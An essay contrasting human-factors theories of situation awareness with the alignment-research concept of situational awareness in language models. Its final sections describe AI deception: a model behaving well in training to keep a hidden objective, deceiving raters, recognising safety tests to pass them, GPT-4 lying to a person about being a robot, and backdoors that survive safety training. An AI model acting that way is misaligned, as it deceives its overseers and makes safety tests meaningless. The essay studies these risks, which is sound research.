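| Pilot flying | Apparently, the fact that the aircraft was stalling | The warning sounded, but neither pilot discussed it |
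| Pilot not flying | His colleague's movements of the stick | His colleague did not mention them, and the sidesticks are hard to see across the cockpit |
| Captain | The course of events during his absence | The co-pilots gave him an incomplete account |
| Air traffic control | The loss of altitude | The aircraft had failed to connect with the control centre in Dakar |

Another gap may explain why the pilots appeared to disregard the warnings. When the airspeed readings failed, the flight-control computers switched from their normal mode, which prevents stalls, to a fallback mode called "alternate law", in which the aircraft can stall. A pilot who had not noticed the switch could have believed that a stall was impossible.

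Salmon and colleagues point out that the sequence began with a failure between two pieces of equipment, before any person was involved. They conclude that the system of crew, cockpit and aircraft lost situation awareness, and that it is wrong to say that the crew alone lost it.

The analysis shows clearly how many separate gaps had to coincide, and it leads to specific remedies, such as sidesticks that let each pilot feel what the other is doing. It is weaker as evidence for the theory. The analysts took the missing items from what the official report said the crew or equipment should have known, so their list reflects the investigators' hindsight. When a third analyst independently repeated the coding, agreement was 91 percent on the information present but 75 percent on the information missing, which matters most for explaining the accident. The analysts did not measure agreement on the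 links between items, although the theory focuses on them.

The conclusion also follows largely from the definition. Once the pitot tubes and computers count as having awareness, any accident that starts with a faulty instrument is a loss of awareness by the system. *Cognition technology and organizational limits* also treats the crash as a failure of the whole system, but without using this concept of awareness. It traces the crash to a fairly minor breach of the system's limits that set off a cascade of human and technological breaches.

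### What follows from choosing one account over another

Researchers study different things under each account. According to *Is situation awareness all in the mind*, psychologists study the individual, engineers study the objects people use, and systems ergonomists study the interaction between them. For Endsley, a researcher should ask the controller what is happening and compare the answer with the facts. A follower of Smith and Hancock would watch what the controller looks at and does over several minutes, and a follower of Stanton would record who or what passed which information to whom.

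Salmon, Walker and Stanton's *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) says that the distributed method avoids a serious difficulty, because researchers who study exchanges no longer need to know what anyone is thinking. Their later analysis of flight 447 casts doubt on this. One of the four kinds of failure it identifies is the "misunderstood" transaction, with the stall warning as the main example. Classifying a warning as misunderstood requires a view about what the pilots made of it, and the official report could not establish whether they took it for a false alarm, thought they were flying too fast, or never registered it.

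The dispute also affects what people change after an accident. Salmon and colleagues describe a truck driver who drove into the path of a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, killing 11 people on the train. Investigators found no fault with the warning lights or the road layout and could not determine why the driver had not responded. He had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. A jury acquitted him. On the distributed account, the relevant facts also include unreported near misses across the system, site features that hid the train, and a risk-assessment tool that rated the crossing too low for an early upgrade to full barriers.

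This argument is persuasive about the need to look beyond the driver, but less so about remedies. Salmon and colleagues dismiss the boom gates, lights and rumble strips that the authorities installed afterwards as an attempt to fix a broken driver, yet they also count the delay in fitting barriers among the system's failures. Endsley's approach would also have looked beyond the driver, since her list of errors includes missing information. For flight 447, both sides could recommend a clearer display and sidesticks that move together. The distributed account makes more difference further from the controls, where it leads investigators to ask why a captain left no instructions or why a report of a near miss led to no action.

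Stanton and colleagues argue in their review that no single theory is best. They think an individual model is entirely suitable for a pilot running through a checklist, where each step has a known right answer. They recommend the systems approach when many people and machines interact and the right answer keeps changing. They also report that distributed awareness correlates with success at tasks, though some of the studies they cite are Stanton's own.

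#### Whether a device can be aware

Choosing a theory to suit the problem leaves open what awareness a device has. In their 2006 paper, Stanton and colleagues claim only that devices have some awareness "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually relevant information". The gas analyser holds such information, but so does a printed checklist, and later papers count documents among the system's non-human agents. The 2006 paper also gives two accounts of the analyser. One passage credits it with perception, comprehension and projection, because it senses the gas, compares the level with a threshold and signals a danger to health. Another suggests that it may only perceive, while the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects.

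On Endsley's definition, the analyser holds data but does not understand any of it. The designer decided what level of gas is dangerous to people. The analyser would give the same warning if a technician held it over a test canister in an otherwise empty laboratory, because nothing in it represents whether anyone is breathing the gas.

Defenders of the distributed view can accept all of this. Their claim is about what the whole system achieves, so it does not matter for their purpose whether a person or a machine holds a piece of information, as long as it reaches whoever needs it in time. But then "awareness" means less when they apply it to an instrument than when Endsley applies it to a pilot. The two sides therefore do not contradict each other when one says that a pitot tube lost awareness and the other says it never had any.

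The perceptual cycle suggests a test between these two. When a driverless car creeps forward to see past a parked van, detects a cyclist and stops, it completes the cycle. Its estimate of the road directs a movement, the movement reveals the cyclist, and the estimate changes. Smith and Hancock's definition also requires consciousness, so they would still have to ask whether the car is conscious. Gao and colleagues drop that condition and draw the same cycle for both a person and an AI teammate, but only if the machine can adapt its decisions to circumstances, which excludes a gas analyser with a fixed threshold.

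## The objection that the concept explains nothing, and the replies

Endsley and her rivals disagree about where awareness is, but all think it helps explain what operators do. Other human-factors researchers doubt this. They accept that pilots and controllers sometimes lose track of things, but question whether "the pilot lost situation awareness" explains more than "the pilot did not know something important, and then there was an accident".

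### From an unclear term to a circular explanation

Sarter and Woods (1991) made an early, mild version of the complaint in *Situation Awareness: A Critical but Ill-Defined Phenomenon*. They thought the subject was important and wanted researchers to study it better. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes their remark that situation awareness had become a "ubiquitous phrase", which most people used intuitively, without an accepted definition. They stressed that awareness develops over time, and argued that researchers have to study it by staging complex, changing situations and finding out whether a pilot can quickly retrieve and combine the right information. On this view, a pilot who is not thinking about fuel, but could work out the fuel position in two seconds if it mattered, may be aware enough.

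By 1995 they were more pessimistic. Carsten and Vanderhaegen's 2015 editorial, *Situation Awareness: Valid or fallacious?*, quotes them as saying that it seems "futile" to try to determine the most important contents of situation awareness, because the meaning of any piece of data depends on its context. For example, the length of the runway at a small airfield doesn't matter to the crew of a passing airliner until an engine fails. This is a good argument against a general list of what pilots should know, but it has less force against an experimenter who has designed a particular scenario and knows which facts will matter in it.

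Flach made a more serious objection in his 1995 warning to "proceed with caution". He borrowed the psychologist Benton Underwood's distinction between concepts that describe a phenomenon and concepts that name its cause. "Fever" usefully describes a patient whose temperature is too high, but saying that the patient is hot because of the fever explains nothing. Flach thought that situation awareness was valuable as a description, because it draws attention to how closely perception, decision and action depend on one another and on the surroundings. But he called it a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would get in the way of research if it were treated as a cause.

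Explaining an error by a loss of situation awareness can be circular, because the error may be the only evidence of the loss. Suppose a controller lets two aircraft come too close together, and an investigator concludes that the controller had lost situation awareness. Asked for evidence, the investigator points out that the two aircraft came too close together.

To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher needs evidence about awareness that does not come from the error. For example, a researcher could pause a simulation for 100 controllers shortly before a conflict and ask each of them whether the two aircraft are converging. Suppose 60 know that they are, and 6 of those controllers go on to lose separation, compared with 16 of the 40 who do not know. The error rates are then 10 percent and 40 percent, and the correlation between ignorance and error is about 0.35, on a scale where 0 means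 no relation and 1 a perfect one. This result is informative because the correlation could have been zero.

Suppose instead that nobody had questioned the controllers. An investigator infers that the 22 who lost separation had lost awareness and assumes that the other 78 had not. The correlation would then be exactly 1, whatever the controllers had known. A modest correlation obtained by questioning controllers is therefore much better evidence than a perfect one obtained by inferring their awareness from the outcome. Jones's simulation belongs with the first method, but most of the accident reviews that made the concept famous are closer to the second.

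### The folk-model charges

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the objection to human factors more broadly, arguing that the field relied on common-sense labels that passed for scientific explanations. They took the term "folk model" from the philosopher Stephen Stich. Their main example was complacency, the idea that operators come to trust automation too much and stop checking it, but they made the same criticisms of situation awareness.

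The main reply came from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation*, which surveyed the experiments on all three constructs. They had a stake in the dispute, since Dekker and Woods had earlier dismissed their framework for deciding what to automate as "abracadabra".

#### Definition by substitution

Dekker and Hollnagel argue that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into smaller parts that researchers can measure. Suppose a crew fails to notice that the autopilot has changed mode, and a report puts this down to complacency. Complacency might then be defined as overconfidence, or as too much satisfaction with the system, but each of these needs explaining as much as the word it replaced. A more useful account would be that neither pilot looked at the mode display for two minutes after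 the change, although crews on that aircraft normally check it every 20 seconds. Researchers could test that account with an eye-tracker.

Parasuraman and his colleagues replied that researchers already measure these constructs through operators' behavior, physiological responses and self-ratings, and that computer models supplement the measurements. This is a good answer for experiments on situation awareness, which can test something as specific as whether a controller knew the altitude of a particular aircraft when the simulation stopped.

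The reply has two other weaknesses. The measures may disagree, and if a pilot rates his own awareness highly but gets the questions wrong, someone has to decide which result is his situation awareness. The reply also doesn't justify the phrase in an accident report whose writers had no measurements.

#### Immunity to falsification

A scientific claim has to rule something out, so that evidence could show it to be wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel argued that folk models such as situational awareness rule out nothing. Suppose three air traffic controllers each let two aircraft come too close. If the first never looked at the altitudes, an analyst can say he lacked perception. If the second read them aloud correctly, the analyst can conclude that she lacked comprehension. If the third announced the conflict but thought he had five minutes to deal with it, the analyst can say he lacked projection.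 An analyst who is free to choose among these three levels afterwards can fit almost any error into the scheme.

Parasuraman and colleagues rejected this charge outright. In their view, a construct is not a statement, so it cannot be false, though a prediction that uses it can be. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that water boils at 100°C at sea level, but not the concept of temperature. They also insisted that the constructs are distinct from performance. If good awareness simply meant performing well, no one could discover that the two were related.

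This part of the reply seems right, because predictions about situation awareness do fail. Jones predicted that people would correct a false picture of their situation more often when something unexpected happened than when something expected did not happen, but found no difference. In a review of aircraft accidents, Endsley also found crews who seemed to understand their situation but made bad decisions.

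Critics can still fairly ask how many predictions would have to fail before researchers gave up the construct. Jones's result gave nobody a reason to give it up, because it concerned which cues people notice. A finding that awareness tests predict errors no better than an ordinary memory test would be much more damaging. Researchers can test for this, so the construct can be refuted in principle, but an analyst who assigns levels after an accident is not testing it.

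#### Overgeneralisation

Dekker and Hollnagel also complained that people apply folk models to situations the models were not designed for. Endsley's theory, for example, is about keeping up with a changing environment when attention is limited. Schulz and colleagues later applied her taxonomy to the ketamine syringe that a nurse had apparently filled at the usual strength instead of the one ordered. Nothing was changing quickly in that task. Perhaps the theory still applies, since the nurse may have relied on a default. But "she prepared the usual strength out of habit" already describes what happened, and it is not obvious what calling it a "situation awareness error" adds.

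The 2008 reply is weakest against this charge. A large body of experiments can show that the construct is useful in the settings studied, but not that it applies to a new setting or that an investigator can detect it from wreckage and a cockpit recording. Both claims need separate evidence in each case, and the same holds when critics bring these charges against studies of language models.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. This goes a little too far. A controller who never saw a conflict and a controller who saw it and chose a bad turn may produce the same radar tracks, but the first needs a better display and the second needs better training. To tell them apart, a researcher has to infer what each knew. The critics could accept this and keep their main point. If a controller did not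 know that the second aircraft was at 35,000 feet, that may explain her error quite well, and saying that she had lost situation awareness may still add nothing.

### The 2015 exchange: test scores or real causes

In 2014 Joost de Winter, a human-factors researcher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a way to end the argument, using measurement theory's distinction between representational and operational measurement. In representational measurement, the numbers stand for relations that exist whether or not anyone measures them. If one rod measures 2 metres and two others measure 1 metre each, the two short rods laid end to end will match the long one. In operational measurement, the procedure itself defines the quantity. A quality-of-life questionnaire may help predict which patients will need support, but a patient who scores 80 does not have twice as much of some substance as one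 who scores 40.

De Winter placed situation awareness and workload near the operational end. On this reading, a controller's situation awareness is their score on a specified test, and the test is worth using if the score predicts something people care about, even if nobody has shown that it corresponds to anything in the controller's head.

The proposal avoids the circularity, but a researcher who accepts it can report only that controllers with low scores lose separation more often, not that low awareness caused this. There is also no reason to expect two tests to measure the same thing merely because both have "situation awareness" in their names.

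Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, called this an "ethical cop-out". He argued mainly that hardly anyone, including researchers, uses the term in such a restricted way. He cited a study which concluded that lost awareness causes more incidents when the captain is flying than when the first officer is, but a test score could not cause incidents.

Investigators also treat it as a cause. By Dekker's account, 85 percent of the reports that Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to a "loss of situation awareness". The figure is better evidence of how common the phrase had become than of what investigators concluded, because a report can use the phrase without naming it as a cause. His stronger example is the accident at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, when an airline crew took off from the wrong runway and 49 people died, including the captain.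 Dekker says that the US investigators explained the accident by combining complacency with lost awareness. He had already argued, crediting Flach, that this combination is circular: the crew lost awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost awareness. An airport can't learn what to change from either half of that explanation. Someone would have to find out why the crew mistook one runway for the other, for example by checking what they could see of the signs and lights from where they were.

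#### When the phrase reaches a court

Dekker was most worried about courts. He described the trial of an operator after an accident that killed two people. The prosecution argued that the operator had "lost situation awareness" and that this amounted to criminal negligence. He also cited an inquest into the deaths of three British soldiers whom an American jet bombed in Afghanistan in 2007. The coroner found that the crew had lost "situational awareness" and were looking at the wrong village.

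In these cases, a phrase that once described what somebody did not know now states what they had a duty to know. Dekker illustrated the danger with an imaginary cross-examination. A lawyer shows a doctor a real article on anaesthesia by Schulz, Endsley and colleagues, which opens by calling accurate situation awareness "integral" to optimal performance. The doctor agrees. The lawyer then establishes that the doctor did not know a particular combination of drugs had caused this patient problems 18 years earlier, when the patient lived in another state, and ends the questioning.

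Any accident can be blamed on "loss of situation awareness" because someone who knows the outcome can always find a fact that the operator lacked. Dekker argues that the term just describes the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. That difference exists after every accident, so it can't be used to tell careless operators from careful ones. He traces the mistake to the idea that the mind mirrors the world, which treats anything missing from the operator's awareness as a fault in the operator's mind.

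Billings's distinction between ideal and attainable awareness would help the doctor here. Nobody could expect her to know about an old reaction in another state if the hospital's records did not mention it. But her lawyer would have to know the distinction and persuade the court to use it, because the phrase "situational awareness" alone does not suggest it.

Dekker's cases show that researchers cannot make the phrase harmless by agreeing on a modest definition among themselves. They do not show that the concept is invalid, since a prosecutor can also misuse a valid blood test. De Winter's definition, taken strictly, would have supported Dekker's argument. Nobody gave the Lexington crew a test, so under this operational definition they had no situation awareness score, and a report that they had lost situation awareness would be meaningless.

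#### Endsley's rejoinder

Endsley replied in the same issue with *Situation awareness: Operationally necessary and scientifically grounded*. As Carsten and Vanderhaegen summarise it, she argued that the construct is valid, distinct from others and backed by a theory, and that it helps people diagnose flaws in a system's design. She rejected the suggestion that using the construct means blaming the operator.

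Her earlier work supports her on both points. She intended her 1988 measuring technique for cockpit designers, and she and Jones drew advice about displays from their experiments. A designer who learns that most crews overlook a reading will change the display. Her theory does not imply blame, but the terms in her taxonomy make it easy to blame crews, because a reader who sees only the total number of awareness errors will also blame the crew for those caused by missing data.

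Others in the exchange took positions in between. Patrick Millot thought the concept was imperfect but that researchers should keep and improve it. Salmon, Walker and Stanton accepted much of what Dekker wrote about individuals, and argued for treating awareness as a property of the whole system.

### The dispute since 2024

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, returned to the subject of blame without mentioning situation awareness. They criticise the field's habit of treating human variability as a defect that training, procedures, design and automation should remove. They argue that systems work only because people vary what they do. Designers plan for "work-as-imagined", which always differs from "work-as-done", and operators adjust for the difference. In their example from heart surgery, a new monitoring system did not show rapid changes in blood pressure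 the way the anaesthetists needed. Before each operation, the staff plugged in cables, labelled channels, reset the sensors and rearranged the display until they had what they called the "normal" screen.

When such adjustments fail, Hollnagel and Dekker write, the field is left asking why the user was not more perfect. They point to the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. Some people blamed the pilots afterwards. "Loss of situation awareness" could be used to support that blame, but the concept could equally well have led investigators to look beyond the pilots. The pilots could not have had a correct mental model of software that nobody had told them about, and an investigator following Endsley's account would ask why they had not been told. Endsley testified to Congress about the 737 MAX in 2019, and she and Sasangohar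 blame many such failures on weak regulation in the United States (*Human factors and ergonomics*, 2025).

De Winter has meanwhile become much more critical. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure*, Matthews, de Winter and Hancock (2020) said researchers could either treat workload scores operationally or try to develop measurements that correspond to something real. In *Ergonomics & Human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2024) called workload and situation awareness invalid constructs. They don't object to finding out whether an operator understands the task, but they argue that it is a mistake to treat the measurement as a psychological entity that looks more coherent, and better at predicting performance, than it is.

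Endsley and Sasangohar replied that Parasuraman and colleagues had "thoroughly debunked" the folk-model critique. That is too strong, because Parasuraman and colleagues offered little on overgeneralisation in their 2008 reply. Endsley and Sasangohar also cited Endsley's meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 243 studies. Awareness predicted performance in 89 percent of the studies that used objective measures, with an average correlation of 0.46.

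De Winter and Eisma rely on a different meta-analysis, *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich, Cox and colleagues, 2021), which collected 678 results from 77 papers. It found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, and individual results could plausibly fall anywhere from -0.15 to 0.60. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so differences in awareness account for about 7 percent of the differences in performance on Bakdash's average and about 21 percent on Endsley's.

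The way each side selected its results may explain part of the gap. An earlier paper, *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), objected that Endsley's synthesis used statistical significance to score and select results. In a study of 20 people, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true correlation is 0.2, the only positive results that pass are those that chance has pushed to more than double the true value, so their average will be far too high.

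Endsley and Sasangohar do not address this objection. They argue instead that the 2021 analysis ignored which aspects of awareness should, according to the theory, affect which aspects of performance. This is reasonable, since a controller's knowledge of fuel states has little to do with keeping aircraft apart, and including such pairs will lower the average. But researchers have to name the relevant pairs before they see the results. If they choose them afterwards, the theory again becomes unfalsifiable, which is what Dekker and Hollnagel complained about.

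*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, again found a moderate positive link between situation awareness and performance. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, now accept that awareness measures predict performance, and think the correlation might approach 0.5 under ideal conditions, but they deny that this makes the construct valid. Self-ratings of almost anything, including workload and self-confidence, tend to correlate with performance at between 0.2 and 0.5. Psychologists often give new names to much the same thing and then correlate each with success, a problem known as construct proliferation. De Winter and Eisma want evidence that "low situation awareness" differs from being distracted or forgetful, or from believing that one could have done better.

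This objection applies most clearly to self-ratings, and less clearly to tests of what someone knows, such as asking a controller for an aircraft's altitude. De Winter and Eisma answer that, in Bakdash's results, it seems to make no difference whether researchers ask for a single self-rating or use a more elaborate test. They also suggest that AI could now predict performance directly from large amounts of data, without explanatory constructs. Even if it can, a designer would still need to know what the operator had missed in order to fix the display.

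Endsley has some evidence that awareness at least differs from workload. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) measured both in people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and found that awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. Most of the critics would expect busy people to notice less. To meet de Winter and Eisma's demand, a study would have to measure awareness, distraction and memory in the same operators, each in more than one way, and show that awareness scores still predicted errors after controlling for distraction and memory.

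## How alignment researchers redefined the term for language models

While human-factors researchers argued over whether situation awareness explained anything, writers on AI safety were approaching a similar idea. They worried that machines might resist correction, and they wanted to know what such a machine would have to understand about itself before its resistance became dangerous. For several years they used other names for that understanding.

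### Earlier ideas under other names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, pointed out in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that nobody needs to worry about an AI protecting its off-switch until it knows that it has one and that pressing the switch would stop it achieving its other goals. He called the broader kind of knowledge "big-picture strategic awareness". According to *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an undated entry in the online reference work Arbital, an AI with this awareness understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that the programmers around it have beliefs and goals it can predict, and that the wider world can help it get what it wants. The entry says engineers should have a working solution to the off-switch problem before a system gains this awareness, because afterwards the system may start looking for ways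 around their defences.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explained in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* why such knowledge might matter during training. Training adjusts a system until it scores well on an objective the developers chose. A system that makes plans might pursue a different objective and score well only because it knows that a low score would get it changed. They called this "deceptive alignment".

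Their example is a robot on a grid of nine squares. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs. The first two are training, and the developers can change the robot only after one of those. If it goes to B in either, they will alter it so that it wants A from then on. A robot that goes to B on the first run will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three. A robot that knows these rules will therefore go to A during training and to B afterwards.

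Hubinger and colleagues derive three conditions for deceptive alignment, and the robot example shows why each is needed. The robot must care about later runs, or it would go to B now. It must know that training is selecting for some objective, and roughly what that objective is, or it would have no reason to avoid B during training. It must also expect training to end, because if every run were a training run, going to A would gain it nothing.

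A system's knowledge that it is being selected comes closest to what later writers called situational awareness. This condition is not very demanding, since the system doesn't need to know who is training it or how. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a system could pick up this knowledge from ordinary data. For example, developers might give information about current AI methods to a system that forecasts technology stocks, and the system might work out its own situation from that. The researchers suggested that developers could restrict such information, but doubted how far this would be possible.

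Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the term "strategic awareness" in a 2021 draft of his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The 2022 version applies the term to a system that makes plans using a model of the world, provided the model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system should be able to answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is not strategically aware because its model covers only the board. A text predictor with an excellent model of the world would not be strategically aware either if it did not use that model to make plans. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky for a closely related concept.

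*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument but replaces strategic awareness with "situational awareness", which it defines as an AI system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or deployment. The two ideas overlap, but the new one emphasises self-knowledge rather than power. A model could recognise a safety test without knowing what it would gain from more computing power.

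### Cotra's cluster of skills

The papers that made "situational awareness" a research topic credit the term to Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy. In July 2022, her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video and to imitate people using computers, then rewards it for good work on a wide range of tasks. People judge much of that work. Cotra assumed that Magma would build the most capable model it could and take only the obvious safety measures. She did not expect events to happen exactly this way, but used a simple story to make the argument easier to follow.

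Ajeya Cotra used "situational awareness" for a "cluster of skills". These include a model's ability to refer to itself and make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world. They also include understanding the outside forces that shaped it and still affect it, who has power over it, and how its actions affect others.

These skills come in degrees, as Cotra illustrated with examples. The simple programs that control minor characters in video games show no sign of knowing that a world exists outside the game. Laboratory mice may grasp that people control their surroundings, but they know nothing about science. A dog can work out that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren make subtler judgments of this kind about their teachers. She expected Alex to go further, like a student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay marks.

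She placed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, near the bottom of the range. With the right prompt, it would produce text that identified it as a language model trained by OpenAI. But it could not consistently predict text describing its own design and training, so it made little use of the information it had. Later definitions kept this distinction between a model having information about itself and being able to use it.

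Cotra gave several reasons why Alex would learn so much about its situation. Many of its tasks involve helping people, whose ratings contain information about what they like and overlook. People would also want Alex to know that it is a machine learning model, because that makes it a better assistant. Most importantly, Magma wants Alex to do machine learning research, which requires understanding how people build and train models. Cotra thought Alex would find its own nature about as obvious as the fact that objects fall when dropped. Hiding all evidence of its situation from Alex would destroy much of the model's commercial value.

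From this she argued that Alex would learn to "play the training game", meaning it would do whatever looks best to the people rating it, including deceiving them when that earns a higher reward. For example, if a rater holds a false belief, agreeing with it may score better than correcting it. Magma could set traps that give Alex an opportunity to misbehave, and penalise it if it does. Alex would then have a reason to estimate how likely any given opportunity was to be a trap.

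Cotra's argument that Alex would understand its situation is stronger than her argument that it would deceive people. A model that can do machine learning research must already know most of the relevant facts. Whether it would learn to deceive depends on which of several similarly rewarded strategies training produces. Cotra had heard arguments that honesty might be a simpler strategy to learn, even if it earned slightly less reward. She was not persuaded, but she recognised that this question was separate from whether Alex would understand its situation.

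### From a story to a testable skill

Richard Ngo of OpenAI and two academic researchers, Chan and Mindermann, then put the idea into a more technical form in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They describe situational awareness as the skill of identifying which general knowledge is relevant to the model itself and to the context in which it is running, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. For example, a model that knows language models often make mistakes in long multiplication would apply that knowledge by deciding to use a calculator when asked to multiply two large numbers. The researchers credit the term to Cotra and offer "self-reasoning" as an alternative.

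A model with high situational awareness would know how people are likely to respond to its behaviour and what its supervisors are looking for. It would also know that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, and what data and algorithms people probably used to train it. It would know what interface it is using and how people might deploy other copies of it.

Ngo and colleagues take one of their early examples from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4. The model needed a person's help to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the person that it had a visual impairment. Ngo and colleagues note that some of their examples involved prompts that encouraged the model to reason about itself. They are mainly concerned with models that do so reliably without encouragement.

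In a revised version of their paper, they warn that situational awareness "should not be confused with notions of awareness in philosophy or psychology", and say that researchers can test it through behaviour. A model can therefore have a great deal of situational awareness in this sense without having any experiences. The warning leaves open which tests researchers should accept and whether different tests would measure the same thing.

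### No documented debt to human factors

The paper by Ngo and colleagues and *Taken out of context*, by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, did the most to define the term for language models. Neither cites Endsley or any other human-factors research. Berglund's paper cites Ngo and Cotra, and Ngo's credits Cotra. Cotra introduces the term with the words "Let's use situational awareness to refer to" and gives no source for it. The only work from outside computing that Berglund's definition draws on is in analytic philosophy.

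There is thus no documented borrowing from aviation. Cotra may have known the pilots' phrase, which had been in general use for decades, but nothing in these texts suggests that anyone adopted Endsley's theory. If anything, the warning about psychology counts against reading Endsley's theory into the term, because her theory is psychological.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* uses the phrase for something else again, namely people's grasp of how fast AI is progressing.

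### Why it could make safety tests uninformative

Developers test a model before release because they expect its behaviour in tests to resemble its behaviour in use. This is reasonable if the test cases are like a random sample of the real ones and the model responds to both in the same way. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each.

Suppose a model would do something harmful on 1 percent of the occasions when it has the opportunity, and assessors give it 500 such opportunities. If it cannot distinguish tests from real use, the probability that at least one test exposes it is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. If it instead recognises 99 percent of the tests and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only one test in 10,000, and the probability that the assessors catch it falls to about 5 percent. It would then pass all 500 tests about 95 percent of the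 time, almost as often as a harmless model, which would always pass them. A perfect record is therefore very weak evidence that a model is harmless, although a single failure would still be informative.

Berglund and colleagues describe two ways a misaligned model could defeat a test. It could exploit a flaw in the test, for instance by giving human raters persuasive but false answers. It could also behave exactly as a well-aligned model would during the test and change its behaviour afterwards. Berglund and colleagues call the result a "silent failure", because the developers see a good score and have no reason to investigate. The model might defeat a test the first time it is given, if its training data included papers explaining how the test works.

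A model also needs a reason to behave differently when tested, because situational awareness alone does not provide one. A model that wanted to be helpful could recognise every test and still behave the same way. Ngo and colleagues argue that the reason is a long-term goal that conflicts with what people want. A model with such a goal would benefit from scoring well because people would then trust it and deploy more copies of it. Training would also be less likely to change its goal, because training reinforces whatever led to a high score. Berglund and colleagues agree that the catastrophic cases require both misaligned goals and skill at long-term planning.

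Ngo and colleagues point out that small cues often cause large changes in people's behaviour, as when employees work much harder while their manager is in the room. They also mention an experiment in which evolving computer programs came to suppress an unwanted behaviour while researchers were evaluating them and to resume it afterwards. Those programs did not know who had made them or why. A system can therefore defeat a test by responding to a crude cue, and assessors should not be reassured just because a model knows little about itself.

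In a related experiment, Ngo and colleagues gave GPT-4 news articles and asked whether each could have been in its pretraining data. It classified all of them correctly, mainly by using information about its training cutoff date. Even when they removed the dates from the articles, it could use clues such as a person having a different job from the one in its training data. This shows that a model can detect when a text is newer than its training data. It is weaker evidence that a model can recognize safety tests, since assessors can write tests using up-to-date material.

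They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the date as the signal. The bad behaviour often survived later safety training. The experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but not that it would arise on its own, because the researchers had trained it in.

Developers cannot easily solve the problem by keeping models ignorant. A model gives better advice if it knows what it is likely to get wrong, what people usually want from an AI system, and which tasks are beyond it. Ngo and colleagues expect training to reward this knowledge because it is useful, but the same knowledge would help a model recognise a test.

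### Berglund's three-part definition

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. On their account, a model is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows in technical detail how people develop models like itself, including how they train, test and deploy them. The standard they have in mind is a human machine learning engineer.
2. It can recognise which of these stages it is currently in, at least where there is some difference to detect.
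3. Its knowledge on both points is self-locating, which means that it knows the facts are about itself.

They explain self-locating knowledge with an example about the actor Brad Pitt. Suppose he develops amnesia so severe that he forgets his own name. He can learn facts about Brad Pitt from a newspaper article without learning that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Pitt needs medicine every day for a serious illness, he will not look for any until it occurs to him that the article might be about him.

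Similarly, a language model might be able to write an accurate essay on how a certain family of models could score well on a safety test. But if it did not know that it belonged to that family, it would not use this information when taking the test.

The definition is stricter than Cotra's usage, in which a dog has some situational awareness. It is also stricter than the argument about testing requires. A model that had learned to spot the typical wording of safety tests, but could not explain how people train models, would fail the first condition and might still defeat the tests.

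In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues turn the definition into conditions on behaviour that researchers could check. A model "knows" a statement if it answers "Yes" to every way of asking whether the statement is true. Under this definition, a model that says "Yes" to everything knows everything, so they suggest also requiring logical consistency. A model that hid what it knew would also count as ignorant, which is a problem when the concern is deception.

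The formal version of self-locating knowledge has a different weakness. It requires a model that knows which answer would earn it the highest reward to give that answer. Suppose a model recognises a test, knows that flattering the rater would score best, and answers honestly anyway. By this rule it lacks situational awareness, although it understands its situation. The rule combines what a model knows with what it is trying to do, much as the Air Force's definition combined a pilot's understanding with execution. Berglund and colleagues claim only that the concept can be made precise, not that their formalisation is particularly good.

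#### How a text predictor might learn what it is

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for being right about itself, but Berglund and colleagues speculate that accurate information about itself could help it predict. Suppose its developers removed any document that shared a run of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with another document, and the training data includes a paper describing this rule. If the first 1,999 tokens of a document match one the model has already seen, it can infer that the next token must be different. To use the rule, it has to identify the text it is predicting as part of the data the paper describes.

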